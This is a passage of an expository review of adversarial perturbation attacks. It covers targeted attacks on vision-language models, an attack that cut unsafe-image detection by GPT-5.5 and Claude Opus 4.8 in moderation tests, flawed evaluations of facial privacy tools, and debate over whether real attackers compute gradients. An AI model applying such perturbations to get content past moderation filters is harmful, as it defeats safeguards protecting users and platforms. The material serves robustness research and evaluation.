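Judging by the references, "Claude 4.6" appears to be Claude Sonnet 4.6 and "Gemini 3.1" appears to be Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so neither is the largest model in its family. The rates at the two smaller budgets are all whole numbers, probably because those tests used only about 100 images.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues' objection to untargeted tests at 16/255 applies less here, because the attack had to produce a particular description. Two weaker attacks in the same comparison succeeded only 2.1% and 0.6% of the time, so the judge rarely finds a match by chance. It is less clear that the changes would go unnoticed by people. When Nie and colleagues magnified their perturbations, outlines related to the chosen image became visible. The researchers assess visibility by the average size of the changes, which is a poor substitute for asking people.

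An attack's reported success rate can depend as much on how success is defined as on the attack itself. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), with perturbations also limited to 16/255, an attack fooled GPT-4o on 97% of images but produced the intended description on 79%. The figures were 89% and 67% for Gemini 2.0, and 67% and 26% for Claude 3.5.

It is hard to tell whether newer models are more robust, because studies judge attack success differently. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 with a method called M-Attack, while Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% for the same method on GPT-5.4. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) likewise found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models. But M-Attack's targeted success rate was 7% on Claude 3.5 in *SGHA-Attack* and 42.8% on Claude 4.6 in Nie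 and colleagues' tests. A model that resists an older attack may also still be vulnerable to a newer one. Nie and colleagues' own method raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 29.1% to 77.2% with the same surrogates.

The test closest to a harmful use concerned content moderation. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether images contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. The attack reduced the share of unsafe images detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. In a separate test on describing images, letting GPT-5.5 reason at length did not help. The attack succeeded 70% of the time with high reasoning effort and 64% with none. The moderation test used only general-purpose models, whereas a platform's moderation system may include other filters, account checks and human reviewers.

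### Privacy tools for photographs of faces

Facial privacy tools use adversarial attacks for a legitimate purpose. They add a small perturbation to a photograph before its owner posts it, to stop face recognition systems from matching it to that person. Published tests report success rates above 90% against recognisers that were not used as surrogates. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined 13 methods and found that most of these tests do not process photographs as a deployed system would.

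A deployed face recognition system finds the face, locates five landmarks on it, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and crops it. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that every method published since 2022 whose evaluation they could read was tested without the alignment, many of them on whole photographs shrunk to the size the recogniser expects. The team scored the same 1,000 protected photographs under the usual test and under realistic processing. A momentum attack with a budget of 16/255 protected 54.8% of them in the usual test but only 24.3% after realistic processing. The team's own earlier attack, which spreads its budget unevenly, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. On three newer recognisers, the momentum attack lost 90% to 98% of its measured protection, and the team's attack lost 20% to 69%.

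Cropping causes little of this loss. The aligned crop samples the face at 1.28 times the rate of the shrunken photograph, so a pattern tuned to one pixel grid is weaker on the other. Moving the grid by half a pixel weakened the momentum attack by up to 55.5 percentage points. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included the alignment step in the gradient computation, protection rose by 24 to 58 points on the newer recognisers and a commercial system. Perturbations can therefore work on deployed systems, provided the attacker knows roughly how the system prepares images.

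Let R be the processing that the system applies to every photograph. R acts after the attack map T, so the recogniser receives the distribution (R∘T)#P. A test with a different R measures the recogniser on a different distribution of attacked photographs, even though the original photographs and the perturbations are the same.

The decision threshold is another source of error. A recogniser declares a match when the similarity of two faces exceeds this threshold. Ten of the 13 methods use the same four thresholds from 2021, which should match about 1% of pairs of different people. On whole photographs, they match 2.3% to 5.4%, so they are too low. A low threshold makes it harder for people to avoid being matched to themselves but easier to pass as someone else, so the results understate success at evasion and overstate success at impersonation. Correcting the thresholds more than halved two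 published results for impersonation.

Success rates can also misrepresent the size of an effect. In a separate test on 300 photographs, realistic processing lowered the momentum attack's success rate by 2.7 percentage points at 8/255, 22.2 at 16/255 and 5.2 at 32/255. The drop was small at 8/255 because the attack protected only 3.2% of photographs even without processing, and at 32/255 because most attacks succeeded by a wide margin. The average change in similarity was nearly the same at all three budgets (0.030, 0.037 and 0.028). Success rates for vision-language models depend on a cut-off in the same way.

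### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) said it was unclear how the standard model of small perturbations applies to deployed systems. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that actual attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics. The team included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

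Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the company's detector could not classify about 9,000 pages with confidence and passed them to human analysts. The researchers found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found simple tricks that had been known for decades.

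Their other two case studies suggest why attackers might not bother with gradients. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that need many queries. The system also does not respond immediately, so an attacker may not learn which attempt failed or why. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so the attack with the fewest queries was not the quickest.

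Specialists in network intrusion detection have largely accepted the argument that real attackers don't compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients and that such systems are not built to answer outsiders' queries. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify an attacker who computes gradients, which is a more cautious claim than their paper's title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients".

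In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris conclude that most companies should not build robust models. They compare the cost of attacks with the cost of lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. If all errors cost the same, a robust model is worthwhile only when it loses less accuracy than A × p, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, before counting the extra cost of training.

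The conclusion depends heavily on what an attack costs the victim. If an error caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, a loss of about 8.7 points is acceptable under the same model. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. They also assume that a robust model defeats every attack, which greatly overstates what today's defences can do.

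An attacker can exploit the same weakness as a gradient-based attack without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best. Square Attack does something similar with images. Whether criminals compute gradients therefore matters less to a defender than how many attempts they can make. NIST's separate reason for studying white-box attackers is to test systems against the worst case. That reason holds even if no such attacker exists.

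### What the records miss

The phishing sample is very unlikely to have contained the most successful attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this kind blocks pages it confidently recognises as imitations, lets through pages that score low, and sends those in between to analysts. An attacker who followed Biggio and colleagues' advice to aim for a confident misclassification would produce pages that score low, which the analysts do not review. The sample is therefore good evidence that simple tricks work, but only weak evidence that nobody uses gradients.

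Attacks that get past later layers of defence can also go unnoticed. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. The researchers knew about these messages only because recipients had reported them, so their collection would miss any message that also deceived its recipient. This is a realistic possibility, since Draganovic and colleagues showed evasive pages to 126 people, and the best-made ones deceived most of them, including computing experts.

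Analysts may be unable to tell how an attacker made an input, even when they have the input itself. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the task as a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is almost impossible to supply, and end their presentation by saying of gradient use, "We cannot prove it (yet)". They call for forensic methods that could recognise adversarial examples.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy includes real-world cases of evasion against face recognition and phishing detection, according to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*. But evasion is broader than gradient-based attack, because a disguise or an altered logo can fool a model without any computation. The incident search by Apruzzese and colleagues is from 2022, so it does not cover attacks on the vision-language models that Nie and colleagues tested. None of these sources documents a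 criminal attack that demonstrably used gradients.

### Real attackers and the formal models

The assumption that perturbations have a small norm fits some real attackers much better than others. Someone who perturbs a portrait to protect it wants it to look the same afterwards, and someone who slips a banned photograph past a filter wants viewers to recognise what it shows, so both have reason to keep the perturbation small. A phishing page has to resemble a bank's website well enough to deceive customers, but it can differ from every page in the training data. For malware and network traffic, the main limit is that the result must still work. NIST notes that attacks designed for continuous data such as images often produce impossible inputs in these fields.

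The privacy tools also fit the assumption that the attacker treats each input separately, since they give each photograph its own perturbation. But criminals can learn from one attempt to the next, as the contest teams did, and can reuse a page that works. Goodfellow objects to averages over independent inputs because attackers can behave this way.

Real attackers do share budgets across inputs, but the budgets consist of money and working time. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common trace, rather than computing an adversarial example. Part of the shared-budget theory would still apply to these budgets. If the cost of each attack is known and the costs simply add up, the attacker should still start with the cheapest targets, just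 as Ho-Nguyen and Wright's attacker starts with the inputs nearest to an error. With a reusable tool, however, the costs don't simply add up, because most of the tool's cost comes before the first attack.

Researchers have hardly begun to measure the costs of these attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.
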